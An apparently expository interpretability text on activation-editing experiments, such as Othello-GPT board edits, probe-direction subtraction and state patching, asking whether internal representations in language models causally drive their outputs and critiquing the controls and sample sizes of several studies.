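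Suppose the probe for box C reads "key" from token 40 and the side-branch answers first go wrong at token 60. A researcher can replace the hidden state $h$ at token 40 with a state $\tilde h$ from a reworded story that the model tracks correctly, or shift it along a direction $d$ that points from "key" to "ring":

$$h' = \tilde h \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + \alpha d.$$

The run then continues on the same supplied text, with a question about box C after each token. If the record at token 40 matters, the wrong answers should disappear or start later than token 60. In a story that the model gets right, the opposite shift should cause the error. The text must stay fixed because the edit could otherwise change what the model writes, which could affect later answers, as injected errors do.

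Adding a random vector of the same length as $\alpha d$ shows how often any disturbance of that size changes the answer. Applying the same shift at another token, such as one in the passage about the weather, shows whether the position matters. Asking about box A shows whether the edit changed the record of box C or just made "ring" a more likely answer in general. Preventing an error is usually stronger evidence than causing one, because almost any damage to the internal state can cause an error but rarely produces the right answer.

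Tang and colleagues used nearly this design. When they erased the wrong mark at "hat", the hat reappeared in the model's later answers.

### Editing the Othello board

In the best-known positive result, Li and colleagues changed the color of one disc in Othello-GPT's internal board. They adjusted the hidden state at the latest move until their nonlinear probe decoded the new color, and repeated this at each layer from layer 4 up. They then compared the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 ordinary positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. Random damage would not produce the right new set of legal moves, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the board.

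*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports the same effect from adding a probe direction at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. It also found that from about the middle of the game, the right moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still worked in 1,000 endgames, with 0.11 errors on average. The order in which two readings appear therefore does not show whether one depends on the other.

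The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), edits to a single layer worked mostly in the middle of the network. In the last two layers, a probe read the board with 99.5% accuracy, but edits had no effect on the next move, probably because the network had already used the board information. In a one-layer network, a probe could read the board, but edits had little effect at any point in the game.

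Li and colleagues edited several layers because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier moves. When they changed a disc at one layer, the probe read the original color again at the next. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes more generally that controlling a state may take several layers even if it can be read from one.

All these edits were made at the latest move, where the model produces its prediction. They show that the output depends on the board encoded at that position, but not whether a wrong board at move 20 causes an illegal move at move 30. An edit may not last that long. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network to predict successive views of two moving discs. When they moved one disc in the hidden state, the next predicted view mostly matched the new position. One step later, the prediction had largely returned to the old path because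 the network had read the unedited history again. A natural internal error could disappear in the same way if the earlier text still contains the right information.

### Failure predicted from the first step

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (May 2026) argues that an early internal signal predicts failure but does not cause it. On Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics answers, the paper's probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier given only the words of that step.

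The size of this gap is uncertain. The probe's 95% interval, based on 89 attempts, is 0.634 to 0.840. The paper gives no interval for the classifier's result on 200 attempts, but a rough calculation gives 0.51 to 0.67, which overlaps with the probe's. The check for problem difficulty, which compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, is also small because only 18 problems for the 3B model and 13 for the 7B model had both.

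The paper tests four ways to use the signal, two of which do not change the hidden states. Choosing the one of 12 attempts with the best probe score gave the 3B model an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Asking the models to retry lowered accuracy by 3 points. These results show that the probe is a poor guide for choosing answers, but they do not show that the state the probe reads has no effect on the model's output.

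The other two changed the hidden states. The paper first removed the probe's error direction $\hat w$ during generation:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the component completely, and at $\alpha = 8$ it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 points. The paper then patched problems with both right and wrong attempts:

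| Change to the hidden state | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with the state from a right attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Mixed, 30% from a right attempt | 52% | 20% |
| Mixed, half from a right attempt | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, weak | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, strong | 61% | 47% |

The collapse to 0% shows that the edit broke the model, but it reveals little about the error signal, even though the paper treats it as its strongest evidence that the signal is not causal. The edit mixed states from two different texts equally, which may create a state the network never produces, and it did more damage than replacing the state completely.

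Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which does not fit the claim that nothing helped. The paper gives no sample size here, but every 7B figure matches a whole number of successes out of 15, so the gain may be just two more successes. The experiments also did not test a random direction of equal size for comparison. They show that this direction is not an easy way to correct the model, but they are too small and poorly controlled to show that the early state has no effect.

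### Right and wrong answers to the same prompt

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts to remove differences between prompts. On 27 prompts, the model gave at least two right and at least two hallucinated completions. It completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, the right answer, and sometimes with Yangon.

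Completions of the same prompt can differ internally only after the model has sampled different tokens, so the difference in written text came before any internal difference between right and wrong runs. For 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed, the predictions separated immediately after the first differing token. Comparing completions of the same prompt controls for difficulty, but it cannot reveal an internal signal that comes before the completions diverge.

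Akarlar next copied the hidden state at the first generated token from one run into another, one layer at a time, with 24 trials per layer and direction:

| Edit | Success, average of 28 layers | Success at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong run's state into a right run | 68.5% | 87.5% |
| Right run's state into a wrong run | 16.0% | 33.3% |

Akarlar concludes that a model enters a hallucination easily but leaves it with difficulty. The evidence for repair is thin. Inserting a correct state from another prompt repaired 12.5% of wrong runs, while sampling again gave a right answer 10.4% of the time. If the layers were independent and each had a true repair rate of 12.5%, the best of the 28 layers would still reach 33% about one time in six. The paper also reports four different success rates for the same repair at layer 20, ranging from 12.5% (three of 24 trials) to 33.3% (eight of 24).

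The corruption result has no control of its own. The model answered correctly in only 10.4% of fresh samples, so any edit that disrupted a correct run could return it to its usual wrong answer. Copying the state from a different correct run, or adding a random vector of equal size, would test whether disruption alone explains the result.

A result from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model shows that such an asymmetry is possible, but it may not be typical. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran a larger and better-controlled test on five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They studied mathematical solutions with one wrong sign, such as a minus where a determinant needs a plus, and fed each solution back into the model that wrote it. Corrupting right answers wasn't always easy. Inserting the average state from wrong solutions corrupted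 79 of 107 right answers in Mistral-Small but none of 130 in Llama 3.3 70B. Inserting states from right solutions corrected almost no wrong ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also subtracted a "minus" direction from late layers at the token just before the wrong sign. This changed between 3% and 81% of wrong minus signs, depending on the model and task, while subtracting a random vector of equal size changed only 1 of 923. But when Llama computed determinants, the edit also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction encodes the sign the model is about to write, not whether that sign is wrong. The edit is also made at the position that produces the sign, so it does not test whether a signal at an earlier token matters.

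### Why a failed edit is weak evidence

In Phi-4, the same subtraction changed only 10 of 281 wrong minus signs, although the layers that favored the sign were just as easy to locate. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, and on determinants the model typically favored the wrong sign by odds of about 54 million to one. Editing a few layers was too weak to reverse those odds, so the failed edit does not show that those layers had no effect.

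Information can also be present at several tokens. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B whether its own answers to trivia questions were right. They used $d'$, which is zero for guessing, to measure how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break after the answer, at one layer, recovered 74% of the loss. This line break comes before the request to check the answer, so an earlier state affected a later output. Restoring the state at two later tokens recovered nothing, although probes could read the signal there too.

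In an otherwise intact run, removing the state at the line break had no effect at any layer. Removing the state at the last token of the answer reduced $d'$ to 0.82 at layer 27, and removing both reduced it to 0.31. A researcher who had removed only the state at the line break would have wrongly concluded that it did not matter.

An edit can also miss the part of the state that the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated hidden states into features and removed those that only the probe relied on. This changed the probe's reading but not the model's behavior. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output far more often than removing random sets of the same size. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing probe directions had about as little effect as random controls on Sudoku and mazes, while changing the full state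 had larger effects.

Brodjian and colleagues found a similar problem in an Othello variant where discs never change color but still determine the legal moves. Edits along probe directions failed. They also trained a network to produce a hidden state for any given board, but its edits failed too until they trained it on a single move number. Its edits then worked well, scoring +0.86 on a scale from −1 (predictions match the original board) to +1 (predictions match the edited board).

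An edit that doesn't change a model's final answer is more informative if it changes something else, because that shows the edit worked. Han and colleagues could conclude nothing from their attempt to steer along a probe's gradient, because the method failed. They learned more from swapping whole states, which usually changed the next candidate but almost never the final answer.
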